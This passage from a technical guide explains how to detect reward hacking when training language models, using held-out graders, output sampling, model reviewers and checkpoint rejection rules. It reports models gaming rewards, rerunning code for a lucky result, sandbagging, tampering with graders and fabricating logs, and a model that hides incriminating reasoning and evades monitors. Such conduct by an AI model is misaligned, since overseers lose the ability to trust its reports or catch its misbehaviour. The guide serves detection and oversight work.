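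All three hacked VerInstruct models ended below the starting model on IFBench. On HealthBench, only self-praise caused a drop below the starting model. The models trained with bonuses for tone and words still improved slightly, but by less than the model trained without a flaw in its reward. A trainer who compared these models only with the starting model would have concluded that training had worked.

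CHERRL's rubric score is part of the reward, so it is not a held-out measure. To check it, two of Wang and colleagues graded responses from 24 randomly sampled evaluation steps. The average absolute difference was reasonably small, at 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this average doesn't show whether the grader became more generous as the policy changed.

Ordinary trainers can't separate a grader's bias from the rest of its score, so the team also built a detection agent that doesn't need that separation. The agent receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from a finished run. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. The best version found hacking in all six runs, for about five cents per run, and its estimates of when hacking began differed from the reference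 onset by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that read three responses at each of 16 fixed steps missed the hacking in three runs. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without it.

### Following individual prompts

The average of a held-out measure, like a component's mean, can hide losses on some prompts. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, looked for such cases in small models, about the size of GPT-2, trained with a learned reward model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Two outside judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated responses to 64 prompts for helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana compared each prompt's responses at successive checkpoints and classified each change by the direction in which the learned reward and the Anthropic judge's rating moved.

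| Learned reward | First judge | Abahana's term | All runs | Run with no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 | 26 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 | 37 |
| Down | Down | Optimization collapse | 99 | 27 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 | 30 |
| At least one unchanged | | Stagnation or mixed | 1,472 | 136 |

Comparing the learned reward with a judge's rating that was not used in training helps a trainer decide what to fix. If the reward rises while the rating falls, the reward needs fixing. If both fall, the training process is probably failing. If the rating rises while the reward falls, the reward model may be penalising good answers.

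In one hacking case, an answer about tax software changed from naming H&R Block and TurboTax to recommending the invented "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' ratings fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4. Such cases were not always visible in the averages. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of the run with no KL penalty, the average learned reward fell and the first judge's average rating rose, but on 12 of the 64 prompts the learned reward rose and that judge's rating fell.

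Many of the individual labels may be noise, though. In that run, 120 comparisons had a clear direction on both measures. If each measure had moved up or down at random, each of the four combinations would have appeared about 30 times. The observed counts of 26, 37, 27 and 30 are well within the range expected by chance. Each judge also rated each response only once. Repeated ratings and several responses per prompt at each checkpoint would help separate real declines from chance variation.

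The two judges' scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 comparisons between checkpoint averages, but in only 75 of 1,920 comparisons of single prompts. The difference comes partly from counting almost any movement as a change. When Abahana ignored changes of up to 0.1, the averages moved in opposite directions in only one case. Abahana calls such disagreement "evaluator gaming", but two imperfect judges can also disagree about an ordinary change in style.

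Abahana tried to predict the hacking cases from measurements at the earlier checkpoint. A simple classifier caught 79% of them, but five in six of its warnings were false. Its performance on new prompts is uncertain because the same prompts could appear in both its training and test data.

### When the second grader makes the same mistakes

In the CHERRL experiment, Arena-Hard alone would have misled a trainer into thinking that the best VerInstruct model was the one trained to praise itself. That model lost eight points on IFBench, but it scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the starting model and two points above the model trained without a planted flaw. The CHERRL team suspects that some hacked responses suited the preferences of Arena-Hard's grader. They didn't test this explanation, and the two benchmarks also measure different skills.

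The reward grader and the held-out grader could plausibly share preferences, because even strong graders have similar weaknesses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, despite earlier efforts to remove them. They also found a bias towards the styles of particular models and sensitivity to the order of answers. If both graders favour confident answers, the policy can become overconfident without a gap appearing between their scores.

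Adding graders reduces errors that differ between them but not the ones they share. Suppose three graders each wrongly accept 10% of bad responses, and the panel accepts a response only if all three do. If their errors are independent, the panel accepts 0.1% of bad responses. But if one trick fools all three on 5% of bad responses, the panel accepts at least 5%. Requiring all three to agree also means rejecting more good responses. If each grader independently rejects 10% of them, the panel rejects 27%.

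*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, for evaluation only. On medical and scientific responses, each model's agreement with human graders was between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to each possible verdict. The study reports similar agreement between people. The panel uses the same rubric as the training grader, so a gap between them must come from the graders, not different instructions. For the same reason, the comparison can't detect a faulty rubric. For example, if the rubric rewards thanks and apologies, the panel will reward them too.

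Trainers have also used several graders in the reward itself, hoping that a policy can't fool them all. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it, and it describes several hacks that the combinations failed to prevent. According to the study, reward models that share the same initial training on text can reveal uncertainty caused by too few human comparisons. But unlike models with separate initial training, they start with the same internal representations, so they can make the same errors.

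*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar limit with language models as graders. The combined reward was smoother than the reward from a single grader, and at first the policy became more accurate on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. With longer training, accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising. The policy had apparently found answers that all the graders scored highly.

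### What the label on a score means

Some reward models return several named scores, which are convenient both as reward components and as held-out measures. ArmoRM, a public reward model, has 19 such outputs, or *heads*, with labels such as helpfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity. It combines them into one score using weights that depend on the prompt. An individual head may not measure what its label suggests, even if the combined score predicts human preferences well, because the weighting can compensate for a poor head.

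Safer responses also tend to be more honest and better written, and ArmoRM's scores for related qualities often rise together. A trainer who uses the "safety" head as the reward and the "honesty" head as the check may therefore be measuring nearly the same thing twice.

Ordinary preference data is a poor test of whether a head measures the quality it is labelled with, since a mismatch between its scores and people's choices could mean that the head is faulty or that people cared about something else. Pairs of responses that differ clearly in one quality and little in others are a better test. For politeness, a trainer could take 200 correct replies and write a ruder version of each with the same facts and length. The politeness head should score the original higher nearly every time, and the correctness head's scores should barely change. If they change as much as the politeness scores, the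 correctness head isn't an independent check on correctness.

A head that passes this test may still become inaccurate during training, because the policy will eventually produce kinds of responses that the test pairs didn't include. Trainers should therefore repeat the test with responses from later checkpoints.

### Choosing a second measure

The most useful second measure relies on different evidence from the reward component. For a support assistant, a program could check the refund date in a reply against the order system instead of asking another language model whether the reply sounds correct. Testing whether customers can follow the instructions would catch missing steps that a rubric doesn't cover. For maths, many training programs use the same code to extract the answer for the reward and the reported accuracy. A loophole in that code, such as accepting a response that lists several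 guesses, will inflate both figures. The held-out test should use separate code to identify the final answer.

People also provide different evidence, but like a grader, they can give high ratings to output that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Human labels are more informative when the labellers can check the result, for example by running the program or opening the cited source.

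When trainers must use another language model as the check, they can measure how often it makes the same mistakes as the reward grader. Suppose people identify 200 impolite replies from late in training, chosen because the policy has by then had time to find the reward grader's weaknesses. The reward grader wrongly accepts 60 of them and the second grader accepts 40. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept about 12 of the same replies (60 × 40 / 200). If both accepted 35 of the same replies, the second grader would be a poor check even though it makes fewer mistakes, because nearly all of its mistakes would be ones the reward grader also makes.

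Trainers can also test directly for a suspected trick, for example by adding an unnecessary apology to 100 replies and grading both versions. If the second grader gives higher scores to the versions with the apology, it shares the weakness. This test only covers tricks that someone has thought of, so trainers still need to read replies where the two graders disagree, and some where they agree.

Trainers will be tempted to add a good second measure to the reward. This may improve training, but the measure will no longer be independent. While it is held out, training increases its errors only if they happen to accompany something the reward favours. Once it is part of the reward, any response it scores too highly earns more, and the policy learns to produce such responses. A rise in its curve could then reflect better responses or exploited errors, as with every other component, and the trainers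 need a new held-out measure.

Using the measure to choose between checkpoints weakens it more gradually than training on it does. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.02, the highest score will overstate its checkpoint's quality by about 0.037 on average. Trainers can correct for this by scoring the chosen checkpoint on fresh prompts. They can also keep one measure in reserve, such as a set of human labels that they consult only a few times per run.

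## Reading samples of the model's outputs

A held-out measure covers only the behaviour it was designed to measure. A person reading the shop assistant's replies can also notice problems that no measure covers, such as the same apology at the top of every reply, or replies that no longer tell customers they will lose their purchase history. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic ChatGPT update, some testers told the company that it felt slightly off.

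*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a trick that would have been hard to anticipate. The model apparently reran the same code until it got a favourable measurement, and its own notes included the line "Try 8 more runs to get a lucky low". A check of the final code might miss this, but anyone who read the model's notes could see it.

### What to record for each rollout

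Readers can only find what the trainers saved. Verma stored one line of structured data for every episode of his search agent, and his book prints an example:

| Field | Value in the example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Question identifier | nq_1182 | Which question and dataset it came from |
| Exact match and F1 | 0 and 0.31 | How the answer scored |
| Queries | "capital of burkina", "burkina faso capital city", "ouagadougou" | Whether the agent refined its search or repeated it |
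| Retrieved documents | a list of identifiers | Whether the right evidence was available |
| Grounded | true | Whether the answer drew on that evidence |
| Redundancy | 0.21 | How much the searches overlapped |
| Refined after a miss | true | Whether a failed search led to a better one |
| Answer | "Ouagadougou is the capital..." | What the user would have received |
| Failure class | imprecise extraction | Where the episode went wrong |

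A reader can see that the agent found the right city, although the episode fails on exact match. The agent seems to have answered with a sentence, while the reference answer was just a name. The scores fit this explanation, because an answer of five or six words that includes a one-word reference gets an F1 of about 0.3.

Verma identified what to repair by counting the failures of each class in each dataset. On Natural Questions, the agent mostly found the evidence but gave imprecise answers. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the search tool often failed to return the right passage. On MuSiQue, which requires several linked facts, the agent's chains of searches were too short. All these failures lower exact match in the same way, but they need different remedies: stricter answer extraction, a better search tool, and more turns per question, respectively.

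Verma also recommends saving the full text of each response, every component's score, the tool calls, and the version numbers of the reward and parsing code. With the full text, trainers can rescore old rollouts after they fix a grader. His training software gave the reward function only the finished text and the reference answer, so he had to extract the searches and passages from the text. A parsing error could have put false information into the log.

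Trainers can save space by storing a hash of each prompt (a short code computed from its text) and a digest of each tool's output. Nobody can read a hash, so they also need a place to look up the original prompts and passages. If they can't save every training rollout, they should save a random selection, because any other selection makes it harder to estimate how common a problem is.

Saving only the final product can hide all evidence of reward hacking. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and two model judges looked for reward hacking. In one type of task, which contained no real signal to learn, the judges agreed on 41 cases of hacking, all of which they identified from the agent's sequence of actions rather than from anything directly visible in its code.

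### How many outputs to read

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of outputs, and someone reads n outputs chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them contains the behaviour is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of outputs, reading 200 gives a 63% chance of seeing a case. Reaching 95% takes 598. This assumes that the reader recognises every case. A reader who recognises only 60% of them will find cases at a rate of 0.6 × p, so the chances are lower:

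| True rate | Chance of finding a case in 200, perfect reader | Outputs needed for 95%, perfect reader | Chance in 200, reader who catches 60% | Outputs needed for 95%, reader who catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 | 99.8% | 99 |
| 1% | 87% | 299 | 70% | 498 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 598 | 45% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 2,995 | 11% | 4,992 |

A reader may not recognise a new habit from one odd reply. If they need three examples to notice a pattern, they would have to read about 1,260 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing that many examples of a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of outputs.

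The same formula gives an upper limit when the reader finds nothing. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n.

If a reader finds no bad outputs in a sample of 200, the 95% upper bound on the rate of bad outputs is 3 / 200, or 1.5%. A shop that sends 100,000 replies a month could still be sending up to 1,500 bad ones. If the reader catches only 60% of bad outputs, the bound rises to 3 / (0.6 × 200), or 2.5%.

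These calculations also assume that the outputs are independent, which is not true of several rollouts for the same prompt. If a trick works on 0.5% of prompts and the policy always uses it on them, reading 200 outputs as eight rollouts for each of 25 prompts gives only a 12% chance of finding it. Reading one rollout for each of 200 prompts is better.

### Which outputs to read

Trainers who read a random sample spend most of their time on ordinary outputs. They can find problems faster by choosing outputs that are more likely to contain them, but they then can't directly use the number of cases to estimate how common a problem is across all outputs.

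| Sample | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Can it give an overall rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Anything fairly common | Rare behaviours | Yes |
| Highest rewards | Gamed components | Faults that earn average rewards | Not alone |
| Components disagree | Trade-offs, and tricks that fool one grader | Tricks that raise every score | Not alone |
| Changed most since the last checkpoint | New habits, including unscored ones | Old problems and small omissions | Not alone |

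Choosing which outputs to read can make a hack much easier to find. Suppose a hack occurs in 0.5% of outputs, but half of all cases are among the 5% of outputs with the highest total rewards. In that group, the hack's rate is 5%, and reading 59 outputs gives a 95% chance of finding it. However, the highest total rewards often come from easy prompts, so reading the outputs with the largest advantages can be more useful, because the next update will reinforce them most strongly.

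Trainers can rank all outputs separately on each reward component and pick those with very different ranks. In a reply that ranks in the top tenth for politeness and the bottom tenth for correctness, the assistant may be apologising instead of answering. Trainers can also compare ranks from the reward grader and a held-out grader in the same way. Neither comparison would pick out a reply just because it lacks the purchase-history warning, since none of the scores depend on the warning.

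To find the outputs that changed most, trainers need to have both checkpoints answer the same prompts. Two responses from the same checkpoint also differ by chance, so trainers should first measure how large that difference usually is. They can also calculate how probable the later checkpoint's responses are under the earlier one, and pick those with a very low average probability per token. This can reveal an entirely new way of answering, but it may miss a response that has only lost one sentence.

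Missing sentences are also hard for people to notice. To make them easier to spot, the trainers can put the old and new replies side by side, in random order and without labels, and ask the reader to describe any important difference. The prompts have to include situations where the behaviour could appear. If 2% of customers ask about closing an account, a random sample of 200 prompts will contain only about four such questions, so the trainers should add more.

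Suppose a reader spends an afternoon comparing 40 pairs of replies about closing accounts. In 12 pairs only the old checkpoint's reply has the warning, and in 2 pairs only the new checkpoint's does. If the new checkpoint were equally likely to lose or gain the warning, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1.3% of the time. This is good evidence of a decline on these prompts.

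Trainers can still estimate a rate from a targeted sample if they also read some of the remaining outputs and know the size of each group. Suppose the components strongly disagree on 2,000 of 100,000 rollouts. A reader examines 100 random rollouts from this group and finds 20 bad ones, then examines 100 from the other 98,000 and finds 1. The estimated overall rate is

0.02 × 0.20 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.4%.

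The one bad output from the larger group contributes 0.98 points to this estimate, while the other 20 bad outputs together contribute 0.4. The overall rate is therefore very uncertain, even though the reader has found plenty of examples to study. Trainers can get a more reliable rate by taking more of the outputs they read from the larger group.

### How reliable human readers are

Human reading is slow. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 paid annotators read conversations between AI agents and looked for persuasion, deception and coercion. Each transcript took 10 to 40 minutes, so reading 598 transcripts would take between 100 and 400 hours.

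Their judgements were also inconsistent. On the 53 transcripts that two people read, they agreed on 68% of the yes-or-no questions about how one agent had influenced another. They agreed 76% of the time about whether an automatic scorer's findings were correct. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

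A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two sets of judgements had κ values of only 0.27 and 0.14. The second is lower despite the higher raw agreement because chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, calculated backwards from the κ formula. Chance agreement is this high when most answers are the same.

People do much better when they have relevant expertise or a clearer question. For the TRACE dataset, described in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed generated transcripts of coding agents, some containing reward hacks. The engineers' agreement with each other (κ) was 0.82. They accepted about 81% of the transcripts as realistic and correctly labelled, and rejected more of those in subjective categories, such as making code needlessly complex.

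*Hippo* (2026) asked two people to review 200 attempts by web agents that an automatic evaluator had marked as successful. They judged whether each success was genuine or lucky, and disagreed on only five. Half the attempts came from those a model had labelled lucky, so the reviewers saw far more suspicious cases than they would have in a random sample.

Trainers can estimate how many problems readers miss by mixing known bad outputs into the sample without telling the readers. Agreement between two readers doesn't measure this, because both can miss the same problem. If a reader finds 14 of 20 planted cases, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 88%. This estimate is imprecise, and subtle natural failures may be harder to find than planted ones, but it is still better than assuming that readers miss nothing.

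### Using a model as the reviewer

A language model can read every transcript, but it will wrongly flag some good ones. Its *sensitivity* is the share of bad outputs it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of good outputs it flags. When bad outputs are rare, most flags can be false alarms even if the false-positive rate is low.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are bad, and the reviewer has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. The reviewer flags 90 of the 100 bad outputs and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 15% of the 585 flags are correct. The same reviewer's flags would be correct 95% of the time if half the outputs were bad, and less than 2% of the time if only 0.1% were.

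The reviewer is still useful at 1% prevalence. People can check the 585 flagged outputs instead of all 10,000 and find 90 of the 100 bad ones. Finding what the reviewer missed is much harder, because only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged outputs are bad. A person would need to read about 2,440 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Here too, measuring misses with planted cases takes less work.

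The number of flags is a poor measure of how common the problem is. With prevalence π, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the reviewer flags a share

π × s + (1 − π) × f

of all outputs. In the example this is 5.85%. If the problem doubled from 1% to 2%, the flag rate would rise only to 6.7%. Trainers can solve the formula for π, but the result is sensitive to small errors in f. With a flag rate of 5.85%, the estimated prevalence is 1.0% if f is 5%, but 1.6% if f is 4.5% and 0.4% if f is 5.5%.

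A model reviewer can agree with a person on most cases and still overestimate how often a behaviour occurs. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) examined 491 confirmed hacks by a coding model to see whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hack or concealed it. GPT-5.5 agreed with a human annotator on 87.3% of a random sample of 150 hacks (κ = 0.70). But it labelled 35.4% of all 491 hacks deceptive, while the human labelled 24.0% of the sample deceptive. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Only one person annotated the sample, so the experiment doesn't show how much two people would have differed.

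A model's review of a transcript is easier to check if it points to specific evidence. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes a prompt that numbers every command in an agent's transcript and instructs another model to list only those that carry out a hack, or to return an empty list if the session is legitimate. The prompt's examples of hacks include editing a grader, fabricating logs and removing hard test questions. A person checking the review can start with the few listed commands instead of reading the whole session.

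### How well current models detect reward hacking

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets into a common format so that researchers could compare reviewers. They tested six models on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. About half the responses contained reward hacking. Each model read the prompt and response and scored from 0 to 100 how likely the response was to be a hack.

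The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of hacks caught against the share of clean responses wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean response, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three hacks score 90, 70 and 40, and two clean responses score 50 and 10, the hack scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

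AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold or how common hacks are, so a high value doesn't mean that most flags will be correct. The table shows results for the five models that reviewed all six datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates, with a threshold of 50.

| Model | AUROC | False-positive rate | Hacks caught | Real flags if 1% of outputs are hacks |
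|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 90% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 89% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 86% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 79% | 11% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 85% | 2% |

If 1% of outputs were hacks, even the best of these reviewers would raise more false alarms than correct ones. Trainers could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more hacks. The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, also had an AUROC of 0.960, but the company providing access withdrew it before the model had reviewed one of the harder datasets.

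The results were weaker on TRACE and MALT, the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns. MALT is a collection of agent transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The four strongest models in the table were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these datasets than on the others. Most of the drop came from missed hacks, as the models' sensitivity fell by 25 to 28 points. This implies that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite caught only about two thirds of the hacks in these transcripts.

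Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, task and type of hack, so tool use may not be the cause. Their test excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed over a quarter of the MALT examples, so performance on very long episodes could be worse still. However, the six models were mostly small and cheap, and stronger models might do better.

Many of the hacks in the benchmark came from models that researchers had prompted to cheat, and hacks that arise on their own during training may look different. The reviewers' accuracy also varied widely between types of hack. The four strongest models correctly classified at least 98% of responses in the reward-tampering category, where a model changes the code that calculates its reward. They correctly classified only 54% to 72% of cases involving interference with the test environment, although this category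 had at most 43 examples.

Small changes to the transcript affected the results. When the researchers removed the responding model's reasoning, AUROC for the small reviewer Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849. On a separate set of 800 responses, the same change lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC from 0.977 to 0.950. In another test, a model quoted the most suspicious passages, and the reviewer judged the response from those quotations alone. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.958 when it chose its own quotations, but 0.879 when GPT-5 Nano chose them. Trainers should therefore test the whole reviewing process, including any step that shortens the transcripts.

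Training a reviewer on known hacks doesn't guarantee that it will recognise new ones. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on five of six datasets and tested it on the sixth, varying which one was left out. Training raised the average AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but AUROC on School of Reward Hacks fell from 0.869 to 0.729 when that dataset was left out.

The number of results an agent chooses to keep may help decide which transcripts to read. In *BAITBENCH*, agents logged their experiments and marked which results to keep. Agents that exploited a shortcut tended to mark more of them, because they repeatedly accepted whatever improved the visible score. In comparisons between runs by the same model on similar tasks, this count alone had an AUROC of 0.759. It is very easy to calculate but too weak to identify a hack on its own.

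### How laboratories review transcripts

AI companies generate far more training transcripts than people can read. According to *Reward Hacking*, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand from the training of Claude Mythos Preview with recursive-summarisation tools, which condense the material in stages. If a review covered 300,000 random transcripts and missed nothing, it would have a 95% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts. But a summary can leave out important details. If each of three stages of summarising kept a rare detail 80% of the time, it would reach the final reader about half the time.

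Anthropic also lists a review of training data as a separate part of the alignment assessment in a system card, a company's published report on a model's capabilities and safety. For Claude Opus 4.6, the company drew a smaller random sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, some of them from partly trained versions of the model, according to a passage from the model's card quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. A model graded the transcripts for refusals and for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming. If such a review found no cases and missed none, the upper bound on the rate would be 0.3% for that mixture of transcripts.

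Both reviews depend heavily on how good the model reviewer is. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of Anthropic's evaluators come from the same family as the model they review, so they may share its assumptions.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring every use of the Astra models with tools inside the company. Taken literally, this would include training rollouts that use tools. The monitoring covers the full sequence of actions and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) as they are produced, and when necessary the system alerts people who can stop the work. It is meant to catch misaligned behaviour, though, so a curt or incomplete reply to a customer probably wouldn't trigger an alert.

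OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but the number of flags depends on how easily the monitor can detect each model's misbehaviour. According to the same card, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and it can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers ask it to carry out sabotage. Astra could therefore have received fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misbehaviour.

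OpenAI notes that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. In its other alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is real. Planting the same known violations in transcripts from both models would help separate better behaviour from poorer detection. In general, a reviewer's verdicts become less informative once training rewards the model for passing the review.

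## Rules for rejecting a checkpoint

Component curves, held-out tests and transcripts can show that a behaviour has got worse, but someone still has to decide what to do with the checkpoint. If trainers decide case by case, a higher total reward and an approaching release date make it easy to explain away one bad result. Verma calls choosing thresholds after seeing the results "a reward hack on yourself". A *rejection rule* fixes in advance the conditions under which trainers won't release a checkpoint or continue training from it.

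### Writing the rule

Trainers first list the behaviours that must not get worse, including those not rewarded by any component. They choose a *reference model* to compare with, such as the one customers currently use, and give each behaviour a *margin*, the largest decline they will tolerate. They also fix the test prompts, the grader and the sampling settings, because changing any of these could change a score even if the model didn't change. Finally, they write down what they will do if a checkpoint fails.

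The shop's rule might look like this, with invented figures:

| Behaviour | Test | Reference | Margin | Prompts per model | If the checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Program checks the order system | 80% | 3 points | 2,200 | Return to the last passing checkpoint |
| Polite replies | Held-out grader | 90% | 5 points | 450 | Change the reward and retrain |
| Warning about purchase history | Account-closing prompts | 50% | 10 points | 310 | Add a reward for the warning |
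| Protecting other customers' details | Prompts that ask for them | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 2,500 | Stop the run; the security team decides |

The margins should depend on how much harm a decline would do. If the shop sends 100,000 replies a month, losing 3 points of correctness means about 3,000 more wrong replies. A 3-point margin would be far too loose for customers' details, because failures could rise sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.5%. With the half-point margin, they could at most double to 1%, and the shop might reasonably want a tighter one.

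Returning to an earlier checkpoint gives the shop a usable model but doesn't remove the cause of the decline. If the trainers continue from there with the same reward, they will probably see the same decline. They don't have to end the run when a checkpoint fails a test. In the earlier example with four types of response, correctness dipped by two points and then recovered. Trainers can keep the last passing checkpoint for release and let the run continue for a while to see whether the behaviour comes back.

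### Separate vetoes instead of a combined score

Each row of the shop's rule is a *veto*, so the trainers reject a checkpoint that fails any one test, however well it does on the others. If they instead rejected checkpoints whose weighted sum of test scores was lower than the reference model's, a gain in one behaviour could compensate for a loss in another, just as it can in the aggregate reward. In the first section's example of a traded-off decline, correctness fell from 0.80 to 0.74 while the aggregate rose from 0.66 to 0.74. A 3-point veto on correctness would reject that checkpoint, but a rule based on the aggregate would accept it.

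Trainers can still use a combined score to choose among the checkpoints that pass every veto. They then get the highest available score without letting any behaviour decline by more than they had agreed to allow.

A veto applies however large the gains are. A checkpoint that gained 20 points of correctness and lost 6 points of politeness would fail the shop's rule, although many customers would prefer it. If the trainers repeatedly want to override a veto, they have probably set the margin too tight. They should loosen it for future checkpoints and test the new rule on those, because loosening it for the current one would defeat the purpose of fixing it in advance.

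A veto on an average can also miss a loss confined to some prompts. In 3 of the 12 settings that Abahana studied, the learned reward rose while the judge's rating fell on individual prompts, but never in the checkpoint averages. Some of those cases were probably noise, so a veto on every prompt would reject nearly every checkpoint. Vetoes on a few important categories, such as refunds and account closures, are more practical.

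### What a passing result proves

There are two ways to turn a margin into a test. A *reject-if-worse* rule rejects a checkpoint only if the test detects a decline. A *non-inferiority* rule accepts a checkpoint only if the test rules out a decline as large as the margin. When the evidence is weak, the first rule accepts the checkpoint and the second rejects it. Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one.

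Let D be the reference model's pass rate minus the checkpoint's pass rate, and let SE be the standard error of D. If n different prompts go to each model,

SE = √[(p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)) / n],

where p1 and p2 are the two pass rates. With a one-sided 5% significance level and a margin m:

- The reject-if-worse rule rejects the checkpoint if D is greater than 1.645 × SE.
- The non-inferiority rule accepts the checkpoint if D + 1.645 × SE is less than m.

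Suppose the reference model passes 80 of 100 prompts and the checkpoint passes 74 of another 100. D is 6 points and 1.645 × SE is 9.8 points. The checkpoint passes the reject-if-worse rule because a drop of 6 points could easily be chance. It fails a non-inferiority rule with a 3-point margin because the true drop could be as large as 15.8 points.

The table shows how often each rule would accept a checkpoint when the reference model's true pass rate is 80% and the margin is 3 points.

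| Prompts per model | Reject-if-worse, unchanged model | Reject-if-worse, model down 3 points | Non-inferiority, unchanged model | Non-inferiority, model down 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 87% | 13% | 5% |
| 500 | 95% | 69% | 32% | 5% |
| 2,200 | 95% | 22% | 80% | 5% |

With 100 prompts, the reject-if-worse rule accepts almost any checkpoint, so a team that wants to release its model has an incentive to keep the test small. Under the non-inferiority rule, a small test makes even a good model hard to approve, so the team has an incentive to make the test larger.

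To give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing the non-inferiority rule, the trainers need about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

prompts per model. For p = 0.80 and m = 0.03 this gives 2,200, and halving the margin would raise it to 8,800. The other numbers in the shop's table come from the same formula. For protecting customers' details, the result is only a rough guide because each model would fail so few prompts.

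Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed. The trainers can then replace 2p(1 − p) with the share of prompts on which exactly one model passes. If that share is 12%, about 820 prompts are enough for the 3-point margin.

Some tests can't use many prompts, especially if people have to read the replies. With 200 separate prompts per model and a pass rate of 80%, the smallest margin that gives an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing is about 10 points. Trainers can accept this wider margin or leave the decision to a person who knows how weak the test is. Reporting a result from such a weak test as "no significant decline" would give a false impression of safety.

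### Many vetoes at once

Every additional veto gives an unchanged model another chance to fail. With 20 independent reject-if-worse tests at the 5% level, it fails at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Using a stricter level of 0.26% for each test would lower the chance of rejecting an unchanged model to 5%, but with 2,200 prompts the chance of catching a 3-point drop from 80% would fall from 78% to 35%. Retesting is often a better use of prompts. If the trainers reject a checkpoint only when it fails the same behaviour's test twice, with fresh prompts the second time, they reject an unchanged model about 5% of the time and catch the 3-point drop 61% of the time. On average, an unchanged model needs a second test on one of the 20 behaviours.

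An unchanged model that has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent non-inferiority tests has only a 1% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all 20 to 80% takes about 5,500 prompts per model for each behaviour, with the same 80% pass rate and 3-point margin. Protecting against bad models requires no correction for the number of tests, because a checkpoint that has lost the full 3 points on one behaviour still has to pass that behaviour's test, and has at most a 5% chance of doing so.

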